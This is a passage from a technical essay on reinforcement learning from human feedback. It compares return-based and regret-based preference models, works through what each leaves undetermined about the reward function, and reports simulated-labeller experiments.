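The argument also holds when the noise is not logistic. If people answer at random 10% of the time, they still choose the segment with less regret in more than half of comparisons. The uneven attention that Xing describes also preserves the ranking, as long as the majority is right in every comparison. But this only helps a learner that uses the ranking. A learner that fits one logistic curve to all the answers together can still put the wrong action first, as happened with Xing's three options.

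### From error rates to the cost of each mistake

A ranking does not show how costly a mistake is. Logistic errors do, and combining the regret model with a theorem of Skalse and colleagues gives the exact ambiguity that remains. Take any action a in a state s. One segment starts in s with a and continues optimally, so its score is A*(s, a). Another starts in s and is optimal throughout, so its score is zero. Under the logistic rule

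P(optimal segment preferred) = logistic(−βA*(s, a))

and solving for the advantage gives

A*(s, a) = −(1/β) log[P / (1 − P)]

With β = 1, an action has a regret of 2 if people prefer the optimal segment 88% of the time. The optimal segment has zero regret, so it serves as the reference point, whereas the corresponding calculation for returns needed an empty segment. The two segments compared here have the same length and start in the same state.

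Comparisons between segments that start in different states add nothing to this calculation, but they can test the model. If people judge regret, an optimal move in one state should tie with an optimal move in any other. If they consistently favour the move closer to the goal, they are judging something other than regret.

To get from advantages to rewards, consider a Boltzmann-rational policy, which is a common model of an imperfect demonstrator. The demonstrator takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(βA*(s, a)), so worse actions are rarer. Anyone who knows A* and β can write down this policy. Going the other way, the most probable action in each state is the best one, and

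A*(s, a) = (1/β) log[π(a | s) / π(best action | s)]

Unlimited comparisons of regret therefore contain the same information as unlimited observation of such a demonstrator with a known β. Theorem 3.3 of Skalse and colleagues shows that the demonstrator's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution. A lemma in their appendix proves directly that A* determines the reward up to the same transformations.

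Neither change affects A*. Redistribution keeps Q* the same, and V* with it. Shaping lowers both Q*(s, a) and V*(s) by Φ(s), so their difference stays the same. To see that nothing else can hide, rearrange the definition of the optimal advantage:

average of r(s, a, s') = A*(s, a) + V*(s) − γ × average of V*(s')

where the averages run over the next states s'. People's answers supply A* but not V*. Now replace V* on the right with any function V that is zero at terminal states. The result is a reward function whose optimal values are V and whose optimal advantages are still A*. (With γ below 1, as Skalse and colleagues assume, no other function can be its optimal value.) Two choices of V give average rewards that differ by shaping, with Φ equal to the difference between them. Beyond that, the rewards of the individual next states can vary as long as their average stays the same, which is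 successor redistribution.

Comparisons of regret thus leave one number per state undetermined, the state's value. In a grid with 25 non-terminal squares and four actions, the 100 average rewards depend on 25 undetermined numbers. If β is unknown, the overall scale of the rewards is also undetermined. These unknowns don't affect the optimal policies, by Theorem 3.1 of Knox and colleagues.

Knowing the form of the reward helps less with comparisons of regret than with comparisons of returns. If the reward may depend only on the state and action, redistribution is no longer possible, but shaping with any potential Φ still is. This holds even in a random environment, because replacing γΦ(s') with its average over next states doesn't change any advantage.

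### When a constant shift shows

Regret comparisons with logistic noise reveal a constant shift exactly when it changes some action's advantage. Without discounting, the three-step route has a total reward of 5 and the six-step route has a total reward of 4, so setting out on the longer route has a regret of 1. Adding 0.1 to every step makes the totals 5.3 and 4.6, which lowers this regret to 0.7. With β = 1, people who compare the first steps of the two routes would then choose the shorter one 67% of the time instead of 73%, so the shift shows up in the data even though the shorter route is still better. If people never erred, this comparison would not reveal the shift until it reached one third per step, where the routes tie.

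The results above also give a general condition for when a shift stays hidden. Comparisons of regret miss only shaping and redistribution, so a shift of c goes unnoticed if there is a potential Φ with

c = γ × average of Φ(s') − Φ(s)

for every action in every non-terminal state. Writing N(s) for −Φ(s)/c turns this into

N(s) = 1 + γ × average of N(s')

which is the equation for the expected number of steps left before the task ends, with later steps discounted. It has to hold for every action, so a shift stays hidden only if nothing the agent does can change how long the task is expected to last. In that case the shift is harmless, because it adds the same amount to the value of every policy.

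### The discount factor

Knox and colleagues say that the regret model is identifiable even if the discount factor γ is unknown, in the sense that preferences determine the optimal policies. Whether the data also determine γ depends on segment length.

Comparisons of single transitions do not determine the discount factor γ. Suppose a learner uses the advantages themselves as rewards. The highest reward available in every state is then zero, so every state's optimal value is zero whatever γ is. The advantages under this reward function therefore equal the original advantages. They fit the data perfectly and produce the same optimal policies whether γ is 0.5 or 0.99. Knox and colleagues proved this independence from γ in their follow-up paper. It does not hold for every reward function that fits, so a learner that has fitted a different one with γ = 0.9 should also plan with γ = 0.9.

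Longer segments can reveal γ, because the regret model gives less weight to later mistakes. If a mistake has a regret of 2, it contributes 2 when it comes first in a two-step segment and 2γ when it comes second. With β = 1, people prefer a faultless segment to one that opens with the mistake 88% of the time. If the mistake comes second, they do so 86% of the time for γ = 0.9 and 73% for γ = 0.5. Dividing the log-odds for the later mistake by the log-odds for the earlier one gives γ, so the learner does not need to know β.

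This assumes that people discount the same way when they judge a clip as when they value the future, and that the weight shrinks by the same factor at each further step. Knox and colleagues note that research in psychology and economics has firmly established that people do not typically discount this way. In hyperbolic discounting, one popular alternative, the weight falls quickly at first and more slowly later. Knox and colleagues therefore advise scepticism about setting γ below 1 by hand, though they call their guidance on discounting speculative.

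### Other reference points

Regret measures an action against the best available one, but people might use a different standard. Someone who watches a robot learn may approve of a move because it improves on what the robot usually does. If the robot's usual policy is π, this person judges by

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

where Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking a once and following π afterwards. Comparisons again reveal the differences between actions, but the best action no longer has a score of zero. Instead, the average score is zero if each action counts in proportion to how often π takes it. A learner that knows π can use this to find the zero.

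Another standard comes from entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its actions random. With α as the weight on this bonus, the value of a state is

V(s) = α log Σ exp[Q(s, a)/α]

where the sum runs over actions. Subtracting this value from each Q(s, a) gives advantages that satisfy

α log Σ exp[A(s, a)/α] = 0

This log-sum-exp condition sets the zero point of the advantage A. It also means that the numbers exp[A(s, a)/α] sum to one over the actions in each state, and these numbers are the regularised agent's action probabilities. Contrastive preference learning, a method for training policies directly from comparisons, uses this score.

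Suppose people's answers show that one of two actions scores higher than the other by 1. The scores are 0 and −1 if people measure against the optimal policy, and 0.5 and −0.5 if they measure against a policy that takes each action half the time. With entropy regularisation and α = 1, the scores are about −0.31 and −1.31.

Both alternatives leave the same two ambiguities in the reward as the optimal advantage. In each case, shaping lowers Q and V by the same Φ(s), and redistribution leaves both unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that the advantage over a known policy and the policy of an entropy-regularised agent each determine the reward up to exactly shaping and redistribution.

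The ranking argument of Knox and colleagues does not carry over, however. The action with the largest advantage over π is the best single departure from π, but it may not be optimal if π fails to use the opportunities that a better action opens up. Similarly, an entropy-regularised agent may rank an action highly because it leads to states where many actions are acceptable. With either standard, the learner needs to know the sizes of the advantages and plan ahead, whereas with the optimal advantage it can just choose the top-ranked action.

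### Counting the value of the end state

Knox and colleagues also consider people who judge a segment by the rewards along it and its prospects at the end, but ignore where it started. The score is

f(σ) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿV*(end)

for a segment of n steps. They call it expected return and find it plausible that people leave out the value of the start state. (The formula in their appendix has a minus sign in front of the whole score. This looks like a slip, since it would make people prefer the worse segment.)

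This score lies between return and regret, and unlike regret, it can be used to detect shaping. Shaping adds γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start) to the partial return and subtracts γⁿΦ(end) from the end value, so the score falls by Φ(start). This change cancels if both segments start in the same state. Otherwise, the answers reveal the difference between the start states' potentials.

Successor redistribution is also detectable, because the score includes the reward of the outcome that occurred. With logistic noise and segments from every non-terminal state, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition up to shaping with one potential k shared by all non-terminal states. A segment that stays in a terminal state would also determine k, because its score is always zero. People who judge this way therefore reveal more about the reward than people who judge regret, at least if they err logistically.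 If they never err, their rankings fail on the gamble, as rankings by return do.

Comparisons of return give extra information because they count where the agent starts, which might seem unfair to the agent. A robot that starts beside the goal and wanders about can have a higher return than one that starts far away and moves perfectly. Such comparisons show how much the starting positions are worth, though not which robot acted better.

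### People who are wrong about the task

The results on regret depend heavily on the assumption that people can recognise good play. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that people will be worse at this where they lack expertise, and compare the assumption to imitation learning's assumption that demonstrators act optimally or nearly so.

Occasional slips do little harm because the model already allows for noise, but consistently false beliefs can do more. Suppose a person is mistaken about where actions lead and computes values V̂ and advantages from those beliefs. The calculation that turned error rates into advantages did not use the true transition probabilities, so it yields the advantages the person believes in. The policies that look optimal are therefore the ones the person thinks are optimal.

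If the person misunderstands the task, the learner cannot detect this from the comparisons. For any set of advantages whose highest value in each state is zero, some reward function produces exactly those advantages under the true dynamics. A learner that assumes the person understands the task can therefore fit the answers perfectly with a wrong reward function, however much data it has.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that should quickly reach a treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure. The person therefore prefers clips in which the robot heads left, and a learner that knows the real grid infers a large reward on the left.

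The source of that false reward becomes clear when one separates the person's advantage for an action into two parts:

believed A*(s, a) = true average of [r + γV̂(s')] − V̂(s) + error(s, a)

The error is the believed average of r + γV̂(s') minus its true average. The terms before it are the true average reward after shaping with Φ = V̂, which is harmless even if V̂ is badly wrong. The error is zero wherever the person knows what the action does. In the grid, it appears when the robot tries to move left off the edge. If the learner uses the advantages as rewards, the robot gets a bonus for bumping into the wall, equal to the value the person attaches to the imaginary jump.

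Marklund and Van Roy propose a score that keeps the mistake out of the reward. Their bootstrapped return is the partial return plus V(end), where V(end) is what the person believes the end state is worth. It resembles the expected-return score, but V need not be correct or have any particular relation to the reward function. The learner fits r and V as two separate functions. In chess, for example, people may favour clips in which a player captures the queen. The learner should attribute this preference to V, because people like the capture only as a step towards winning, and r should reward only winning.

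With logistic noise, comparisons can separate the reward from the person's beliefs about the values of states. When a person compares a step from s to s' with an empty segment at s', the scores are r(s, a) + V(s') and V(s'), so their difference is the reward r(s, a), whatever the person believes about s'. More generally, the beliefs cancel whenever two segments end in the same state.

Marklund and Van Roy also prove a result that uses only a person's ranking of segments of any length. They assume that the person's preferences between lotteries over infinite trajectories follow some reward function, and that the person compares segments by imagining, perhaps wrongly, how each would continue. Under these assumptions, some pair (r, V) reproduces all the person's comparisons, and in any such pair, r ranks the lotteries as the person would. Long segments can take the place of lotteries because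 the share of time spent in each state acts like a probability. In the paper's construction, the person's beliefs affect the reward only through a constant, the long-run average reward that the person imagines the agent earning.

The result holds only if the person imagines a future in which the long-run share of time in each state does not depend on where the agent starts. This rules out tasks with permanent consequences, such as one that can end for good in either a goal or a crash. The constant is harmless for infinite trajectories because it applies at every step, but in a task that stops, it could make a longer route look better.

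In a simulation on a 5 × 5 grid, Marklund and Van Roy gave two artificial labellers the same goal, the top right corner, but only one believed that the grid wraps around. Both chose between random three-step trajectories according to the logistic rule. The learner recovered the shared reward function from either labeller's choices, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, in a task with only 25 states. Multiplying the first labeller's value function by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning considerably, and using pairs that ended in the same state sped it up. The simulated labellers judged exactly by bootstrapped return, so the experiment shows that the method can separate goals from beliefs when its model of people is right.

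If people judge regret, the method does not protect against false beliefs. The learner can fit their answers by setting r to the believed advantages and V to zero, which puts the bonus for hitting the wall back into the reward. Marklund and Van Roy accept that no learner they consider recovers the right reward in this case. Their disagreement with Knox and colleagues therefore depends on whether people value the state they see at the end of a clip or grade each action by what they expect it to do. A person who watched the robot hit the wall would presumably also stop believing that the grid wraps around, and neither model includes that change in belief.

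The regret model can also mislead a learner if people judge return. In another example from Marklund and Van Roy, staying in a good state gives slightly less reward than leaving it, but leaving leads to a bad state where every action gives a reward of −1. People who judge single steps by return slightly prefer leaving. A learner that assumes they judge regret infers that leaving is the better action and sends the agent into the bad state.

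The learner may be the one with false beliefs. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers agents that cannot observe the state and must estimate it with an imperfect model of the environment. People's answers come from real behaviour, but the learner describes that behaviour using its faulty estimates. The paper shows that this adds error to the inferred reward, on top of the error from limited data.

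Economists face a similar problem when they infer what people want from what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether behaviour has a unique explanation in terms of a reward function, a discount factor and beliefs about transitions. Comparisons of regret carry the same information as the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, so the question applies to them too. One approach is to assume that people's beliefs are correct and estimate the reward, but the estimate can still differ from the true reward by potential shaping. Another is to treat the reward as known and estimate the beliefs. The paper describes a study of professional tennis players that takes this second approach, with a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the direction of players' serves then reveals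 how they think each direction affects their chances of winning.

Even a learner that knew exactly what a person believed could go wrong. Suppose the reward depends only on the state and action. Comparisons of regret then cannot rule out adding

γ × believed average of Φ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward. If the believed probabilities are wrong, this is not shaping in the real environment, and it can change which action is best there. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a related point about changes to the environment, where reward functions that explain past behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour under the new conditions.

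## The two ambiguities side by side

When people compare single steps by return, their answers leave one constant undetermined, and that constant can change which action is best. When they compare by regret, their answers leave more undetermined, namely the value of every state, but those values can't change which action is best as long as the environment stays the same. Two small tasks show why. Neither task uses discounting, and people err according to the logistic rule with β = 1 unless stated otherwise.

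### A short route and a long one

An agent starts in state S. It can choose "short", which ends the task in one step, or "long", which leads to a middle state M. From M, one more step ends the task. Every step has a reward of −1, so the short route has a return of −1 and the long route a return of −2.

Suppose people compare the first steps of the two routes. Both steps have a reward of −1, so people who judge return choose each half the time. The short step has no regret, but the long step has a regret of 1 because the agent's best possible total after taking it is −2. People who judge regret therefore choose the short step 73% of the time.

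Adding 2 to every reward turns each −1 into +1, so the long route becomes the better one. People who judge return still split evenly. People who judge regret now choose the short step only 27% of the time, because taking it is now a mistake.

Shaping the original rewards with Φ(M) = 5, and Φ = 0 elsewhere, raises the reward of the long step to 4 and lowers the reward of the step out of M to −6. The long route still totals −2. People who judge return now choose the long step 99% of the time, because the clip includes the reward of 4 but ends before the reward of −6. People who judge regret still choose the short step 73% of the time.

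| Change | Rewards (short, long, leaving M) | Best route | Chance of choosing the short step, judging return | Chance of choosing the short step, judging regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, −1, −1 | Short | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Add 2 to every reward | 1, 1, 1 | Long | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Shape with Φ(M) = 5 | −1, 4, −6 | Short | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Double every reward | −2, −2, −2 | Short | 0.50 | 0.88 |

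In the shaped task, people who judge return nearly always prefer the step that the agent should not take. A learner that plans ahead still infers correctly from their answers that the long step's reward is 5 higher than the short step's. If it also learns from other comparisons that leaving M lowers the return by 6, it will choose the short route. An agent that copied the preferred step would wrongly take the long one.

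The short step has reward x, the long step has reward y, and leaving M has reward z. Comparing single steps by return determines x − y and y − z, so the rewards are known up to an added constant. Comparing them by regret determines only x − (y + z), the difference in return between the two routes. The sign of x − (y + z) decides which route the agent should take, but x − y and y − z do not determine it, because adding c to every reward leaves them unchanged and lowers x − (y + z) by c.

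### The gamble with other payoffs

In the gamble of Knox and colleagues, the safe action returns 0 and the risky action returns 11 or −10 at even odds. People who judge regret prefer the risky action 62% of the time, whether the clip shows a win or a loss. If a win returns 9 instead of 11, the risky action's average return falls from 0.5 to −0.5, the safe action becomes the better one, and people who judge regret prefer the risky action 38% of the time.

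People who judge return rank the outcomes the same way in both versions, so a learner can tell the versions apart only by how often these people make errors. They choose the safe action over a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if a win gives 11, and once in 8,100 if it gives 9. A learner would need roughly 50,000 of their answers to identify the version with 95% accuracy, compared with about 40 answers from people who judge regret.

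This advantage depends on how often people err. With β = 0.1, people who judge return choose a win over the safe action 75% of the time if the win gives 11 and 71% of the time if it gives 9. People who judge regret choose the risky action 51% of the time in the first case and 49% in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the learner needs about 1,400 answers about return or 4,300 about regret. Large gaps are easier to measure when people err often, and the gaps in return are about 20 times as large as the gaps in regret. However, the learner must know β to interpret the answers about return, while for regret it only needs to know which action most people prefer.

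Changing the payoffs from 11 and −10 to 1 and 0 is a successor redistribution, since the average stays at 0.5. People who judge regret still prefer the risky action 62% of the time. The change does show in the choices of people who judge return, who now choose a win over the safe action 73% of the time instead of almost always, and split evenly between a loss and the safe action. This new tie would reveal the change even if they never made errors. Payoffs of 2 and −1 would have kept the original ranking, so only errors could have revealed the change.

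### Which changes the answers reveal

The table below covers the four changes to a reward function for people whose errors are logistic. A zero-reward reference is an empty segment or an absorbing transition that people can compare with other behaviour.

| Change to the reward | Return, single steps only | Return, with a zero-reward reference | Regret | Effect on optimal policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
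| Constant shift | Hidden | Revealed | Revealed if the agent can affect how long the task is expected to last | Can change them if the agent can affect how long the task is expected to last |
| Potential shaping | Revealed, unless it amounts to a constant shift | Revealed | Hidden | None |
| Successor redistribution | Revealed | Revealed | Hidden | None while the transition probabilities stay the same |
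| Positive scaling | Hidden unless β is known | Hidden unless β is known | Hidden unless β is known | None |

Knowing β does not always help determine the scale of the rewards. In the route task, every reward is −1, so doubling the rewards is the same as subtracting 1 from each. People who judge the return of single steps therefore give the same answers before and after the doubling.

The two models make the same predictions for deterministic tasks in which people compare complete trajectories from the same start state. In the route task, under both models, people who compare the whole routes choose the short one 73% of the time. This falls to 27% after the shift and stays at 73% after the shaping, so their answers reveal only the harmful change. Such answers cannot show which way people judge, so testing the two models requires clips that stop midway, begin in different states or involve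 chance. In the gamble, for example, the trajectories are complete and share a start state, but the models' predictions differ because the outcome is random.

With one start state and no randomness, logistic comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward on reachable transitions only up to potential shaping. Comparisons of regret over all segments leave exactly the same ambiguity. Adding shorter segments therefore reveals nothing more about the reward when people judge regret, although the learner may need fewer answers. It does reveal more when people judge return, because comparing returns over shorter segments shows when the agent earned its reward.

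### Planning in the same environment

A learner that only needs to find the best policy can tolerate a great deal of ambiguity. Theorem 3.2 of Skalse and colleagues gives the exact limit. A new reward function r' has the same optimal policies as r if and only if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

average of [r'(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under r. Ψ turns out to be the optimal value function under r'. The condition therefore requires every action that was optimal to remain so, and every other action to fall short by some amount, however large or small.

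In the route task, the condition reduces to y + z < x. The theorem assumes a discount factor below 1, but the argument also works here because every route ends. The original, shaped and doubled rewards all satisfy the condition. Adding c to every reward turns it into −2 + 2c < −1 + c, which holds only if c < 1. At c = 1, every reward is zero and the routes tie. If c > 1, the long route is better.

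Shaping, redistribution and scaling always satisfy the condition, so logistic comparisons of regret are enough for planning in the environment where people made them. Logistic comparisons of return with a zero-reward reference are also enough. Comparisons of single steps by return are enough only if the agent can't affect the expected length of the task, or if the designer can supply the constant some other way. Skalse and colleagues say that most common sources of data are good enough for this purpose, but that noiseless comparisons of return are an exception.

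Reinforcement learning often finds a policy that is good but not optimal, so Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent for a reward function to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just the optimal policy. Logistic comparisons of regret determine the reward well enough to do this, whether or not β is known. Redistribution leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged, and shaping lowers them all by the same amount, the average potential of the start states. If β is unknown, the reward is also undetermined up to a positive scale, which doesn't affect the ranking.

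Noiseless comparisons of regret can fail the stricter standard. Suppose a task lasts one step and offers three actions with regrets of 0, 1 and 10. Regrets of 0, 9 and 10 would rank the actions the same way. A policy that takes the best and worst actions equally often has an average regret of 5 in both cases. That is worse than always taking the middle action in the first case and better in the second. An agent that never settles on the best action could therefore end up with the worse of these two policies.

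### When the environment changes

Engineers often train an agent in a simulation and then use it in the real world, where actions have somewhat different outcomes. Successor redistribution is harmless only while the transition probabilities stay the same. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that a single redistribution can leave every average reward in the old environment unchanged while giving each state and action whose transition probabilities differ any chosen average reward in the new one.

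For example, suppose people judge the regret of the gamble at even odds, and the chance of winning later falls to 30%. Their answers fix the average at 0.5, so the two payoffs must add up to 1. If a win gave −248.25 and a loss gave 249.25, the average would be 0.5 at even odds but 100 at the new odds. If a win gave 251.75 and a loss gave −250.75, the average at the new odds would be −100. Both pairs fit the answers perfectly, but they make opposite actions optimal at the new odds.

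The proof generalises this arithmetic. The payoffs of an action's possible outcomes must satisfy two equations, one for the old average and one for the new. The two sets of probabilities differ and each sums to one, so neither is a multiple of the other, and the equations therefore always have a solution.

The payoffs in the example are extreme because the theorem allows rewards of any size. When an action has two outcomes, its average reward moves by

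change in the chance of winning × (payoff for winning − payoff for losing)

With payoffs of 11 and −10, a one-point drop in the chance of winning lowers the average by 0.21. If a designer knows that the payoffs differ by at most D, the same drop lowers the average by at most D/100. Small simulation errors then do limited harm, although they can still matter when two actions are nearly equal.

The theorem applies to any data that a learner could compute from Q*, including comparisons of regret and demonstrations by a Boltzmann-rational agent. Logistic comparisons of return with a zero-reward reference avoid the problem because they determine the reward of every outcome separately. They still provide no guarantee if the new environment allows transitions that were impossible in the old one.

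As Skalse and colleagues note, Theorem 4.2 relies on rewards that vary with the next state, because redistribution is impossible without them. However, shaping can bring back the same ambiguity even when the reward may depend only on the state and action. Suppose the gamble leads to a winning state or a losing state, and the agent collects 11 or −10 on leaving it. Each state offers only one action, which has no regret, so comparisons of regret reveal only the average of the two payoffs. Payoffs of 1 and 0 would produce the same answers. If the chance of winning were 30%, the gamble would be worth −3.7 with the original payoffs and 0.3 with the alternative.

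This seems to contradict the rule that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment. The rule holds when the shaping term γΦ(s') depends on the state the agent reaches. A reward that ignores the next state can only include the average of this term under the original transition probabilities, and that average is wrong when those probabilities change.

A similar failure can occur without randomness. In the shaped route task, a learner might record the 4 as the reward for choosing "long" in S, wherever that leads. If a new shortcut then made "long" end the task at once, the two routes would tie at −1 under the original reward, but the learned reward would still give the long one 4. Comparing single steps by return would prevent this error, because people would split evenly between the first steps instead of choosing the long one 99% of the time. Comparing complete trajectories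 by return would not, because it does not reveal shaping.

These results rule out a general guarantee, but a particular learned reward can still transfer. Knox and colleagues learned rewards from people's answers and tested them on new maps. Each reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as the cost of driving on a kind of road. The same weights applied to every location, which left little room for shaping or redistribution.

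Another remedy is to ask people about more than one environment. Skalse and colleagues expect this to reduce ambiguity more than adding other kinds of data from the same environment, most of which leave similar ambiguity. In the gamble, comparisons of regret at even odds show that the risky action is worth 0.5 more than the safe one. At a 30% chance of winning, they would show that it is worth 3.7 less. If the safe action is worth 0, only payoffs of 11 for winning and −10 for losing fit both results.

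### Combining the two kinds of judgement

Two kinds of data are incomparable if each reveals some change to the reward function that the other hides. Theorem 4.1 of Skalse and colleagues shows that combining incomparable data leaves strictly less ambiguity than either kind alone. This is because a change stays hidden in the combined data only if both kinds hide it, and each kind hides at least one change that the other reveals.

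Comparisons of single steps by return and comparisons by regret have incomparable ambiguities whenever the agent can affect the expected length of the task. Return comparisons hide a constant shift in reward that regret comparisons reveal, while regret comparisons hide shaping that return comparisons reveal. The theorem does not cover how much ambiguity remains when both are used, but this follows from the earlier results. A change hidden from both would have to be a constant shift that is also a combination of shaping and redistribution. Under the same condition on task length, only a shift of zero qualifies, so the two kinds of logistic comparison together determine the reward of every possible transition.

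In the route task, the two kinds of answer together determine the reward. People who judge return split evenly between any two steps, so all three steps have the same reward t. People who judge regret choose the short step 73% of the time, so the short route's return is 1 higher than the long route's. That difference equals t − 2t = −t, so t = −1. If people never erred, the learner could infer only that t is negative, which is still enough to choose the short route.

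If the agent can't affect the expected length of the task, neither kind of comparison reveals a constant shift in the reward, but the shift doesn't change which policies are optimal.

A zero-reward reference can supply the same zero point that comparisons of regret contribute. In the route task, people could compare the short step followed by an absorbing transition with the whole long route. Both segments have two steps, with returns of −1 and −2, so people who judge return choose the first 73% of the time. If every step earned +1, they would choose it 27% of the time. Once every reward is known, the learner can calculate the regret of every action and predict how people who judge regret would answer, so with unlimited data their answers would add no information.

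Logistic comparisons of complete trajectories by return also make questions about regret redundant, at least for states the agent can reach. These comparisons determine the reward up to shaping, which does not affect regret.

If people never err, however, neither kind of judgement reveals everything the other does, even with a zero-reward reference. In the gamble, only regret judgements reveal the change from 11 to 9, and only return judgements reveal the change to payoffs of 1 and 0.

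Knox and colleagues recommend absorbing transitions as an imperfect fix. Giving these transitions zero reward adds knowledge of the task that is not in people's answers, and it assumes that people place no value on the time after the task ends. Suppose finishing one step early frees the agent for other work that people value at 0.5. They then see the short route as better by 1.5, and the learner infers a reward of −1.5 per step instead of −1. This constant shift of −0.5 is an error if the designer wants a reward function for this task alone, but it correctly accounts for the value lost by delaying other work. People who judge regret could include the same 0.5 in their answers, so judging regret does not avoid the problem.

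Knox and colleagues list other ways researchers have set the constant, including normalising the learned rewards and penalising large ones. They point out that the papers using these methods do not discuss the assumptions about the task behind these choices. In the route task, normalising the rewards to average zero or choosing the smallest rewards that fit comparisons of single steps would set all three rewards to 0. The short and long routes would then be equally good under these rewards.

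### Knowing which judgement an answer expresses

The learner can combine the two kinds of answer only if it knows which is which. In the original route task, people who judge return split evenly between the first steps. A learner that took them to be judging regret would conclude that the two routes are equally good. If it instead took the 73% from people who judge regret as a judgement of return, it would infer that the short step's reward is 1 higher than the long step's. This would not determine the best route, because the constant is still unknown.

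Mixing the two kinds of people can reverse the apparent ranking of actions. In the shaped task, people who judge return choose the short step 1% of the time, and people who judge regret choose it 73% of the time. If more than about a third of the group judges return, the majority favours the long step. A learner that assumes everyone judges regret would then send the agent the wrong way, although nobody in the group holds a false belief or wants a different outcome.

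The answers are not always enough to identify which judgement people made, because comparisons of regret look like comparisons of return under a reward equal to the optimal advantages. But the learner can sometimes rule out regret by checking whether the best moves in different states tie, as they would if people judged regret. In the shaped task, people who judge return prefer the short step to the step out of M 99% of the time, although each is the best move in its state.

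A learner can handle intermediate cases by estimating how people judge. Knox and colleagues define a score that is a weighted sum of the value of the start state, the partial return and the value of the end state. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give the return model, and weights of −1, 1 and 1 give the start-and-end form of regret. But when both the weights and the reward are unknown, an error in one can offset an error in the other. In the route task, suppose people give the end state's value a weight of b and every step has a negative reward t. The scores of the first two steps then differ by −bt, so b = 1 with t = −1 gives the same answers as b = 0.5 with t = −2. Knox and colleagues avoid this problem when they estimate the weights from human answers, because they already know the true reward function.

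Research on combining kinds of feedback usually assumes that the learner knows which kind it is receiving. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes feedback as a choice from a set of options, where a grounding function maps each option to the trajectories it stands for. In this model, the person tends to choose options whose trajectories have more reward. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies this scheme to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections, demonstrations and comparisons. In a comparison, the options are two trajectories, and each stands for itself.

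Under this scheme, questions about return and regret look the same because both offer the same two clips. Mapping each clip to itself followed by the best continuation would not solve this, because the best continuation depends on the unknown reward function and the scheme's grounding function does not. The mapping would also fail to subtract the value of the start state, which matters when the clips begin in different places. A learner that uses both judgements therefore needs a separate scoring rule for each.

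Once it has such rules, the learner can choose which question to ask. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* proposes asking for whichever kind of feedback should reduce uncertainty about the reward the most. Suppose the learner in the route task has established that all steps have the same reward, and considers −1 and +1 equally likely. Another comparison of single steps by return would provide no information, because the answer would be a coin toss under either reward. A comparison of the two first steps by regret favours the short one 73% of the time if the reward is −1 and 27% if it is +1, so one answer provides about 0.16 bits of the 1 bit needed. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) likewise has the robot fix the form of each question before the person answers. A designer could do the same here by asking some people which clip earned more and others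 which clip shows better decisions, though people may not judge the way they are asked to.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that different sources of feedback may conflict and that learners need a way to combine them. Some feedback may only appear to conflict. The 99% for the long step and the 73% for the short step in the shaped task come from the same reward function, so averaging them or discarding one as unreliable would lose useful information.

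*MAVRL* (2026) provides some experimental support for combining types of feedback, though not for this particular pair. It compares rewards learned in a grid world from demonstrations, pairwise preferences, ratings and stop signals. Preferences covered more of the grid than demonstrations did, but the reward learned from them could be high in frequently visited intermediate states that were not the best ones. Either unresolved shaping or a shortage of data could cause this error. Ratings reliably identified the goal but gave little information about the area around it. The reward learned from all four types together was close to the true reward.

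Another approach tolerates answers that depart from the assumed model. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) lets each source's choice probabilities differ from the expected ones, provided the differences add up to no more than a fixed budget. The regret in its title is the learner's shortfall over time. This approach suits occasional or fading errors better than it suits people who judge by a different measure. In the original route task, if someone judges regret when the learner expects return, their choice probability differs from the expected one by 0.23 every time they compare the first steps, so 1,000 such answers would use up a budget of 230.

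## Experiments with simulated labellers

The theorems assume unlimited answers and a learner that finds a perfect fit. To test how well learning works with a few dozen or a few thousand answers, researchers replace the person with a program. The program uses the true reward function to score two segments by return or by regret, then picks one. The learner receives only the choices. Because the researchers know the true reward function, they can measure how well an agent performs when it follows the learned one. They can also choose whether the learner's assumption about the labeller is correct, although simulated labellers cannot show how people judge.

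### When the learner's assumption is right

In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues generated 100 deterministic grids with 15 to 150 cells each. A vehicle starts in a random cell and moves one cell at a time, and each step carries a penalty of 1. Every grid has one destination, which ends the task with a reward of up to 50. In some grids, up to 30% of the cells end the task with a penalty of 5, 10 or 50. Other cells add a bonus of 1 or a penalty of 2, 5 or 10 when the vehicle enters them.

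Each segment consisted of a random start cell and three random actions. Two simulated labellers compared the same pairs of segments, one by return and the other by regret, and each learner received the answers from the labeller that matched its assumption. The labellers either made no errors or made errors according to the logistic rule with β = 1. Both learners always assumed logistic errors, but they could still fit error-free answers because larger rewards make errors rarer under that rule. A planning algorithm then found the best policy under each learned reward function. Knox and colleagues scored this policy by its true return, on a scale where random driving gets 0 and optimal driving gets 1, and called anything above 0.9 near-optimal.

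| Comparisons | Grids with near-optimal driving, regret (of 100) | Grids with near-optimal driving, return (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

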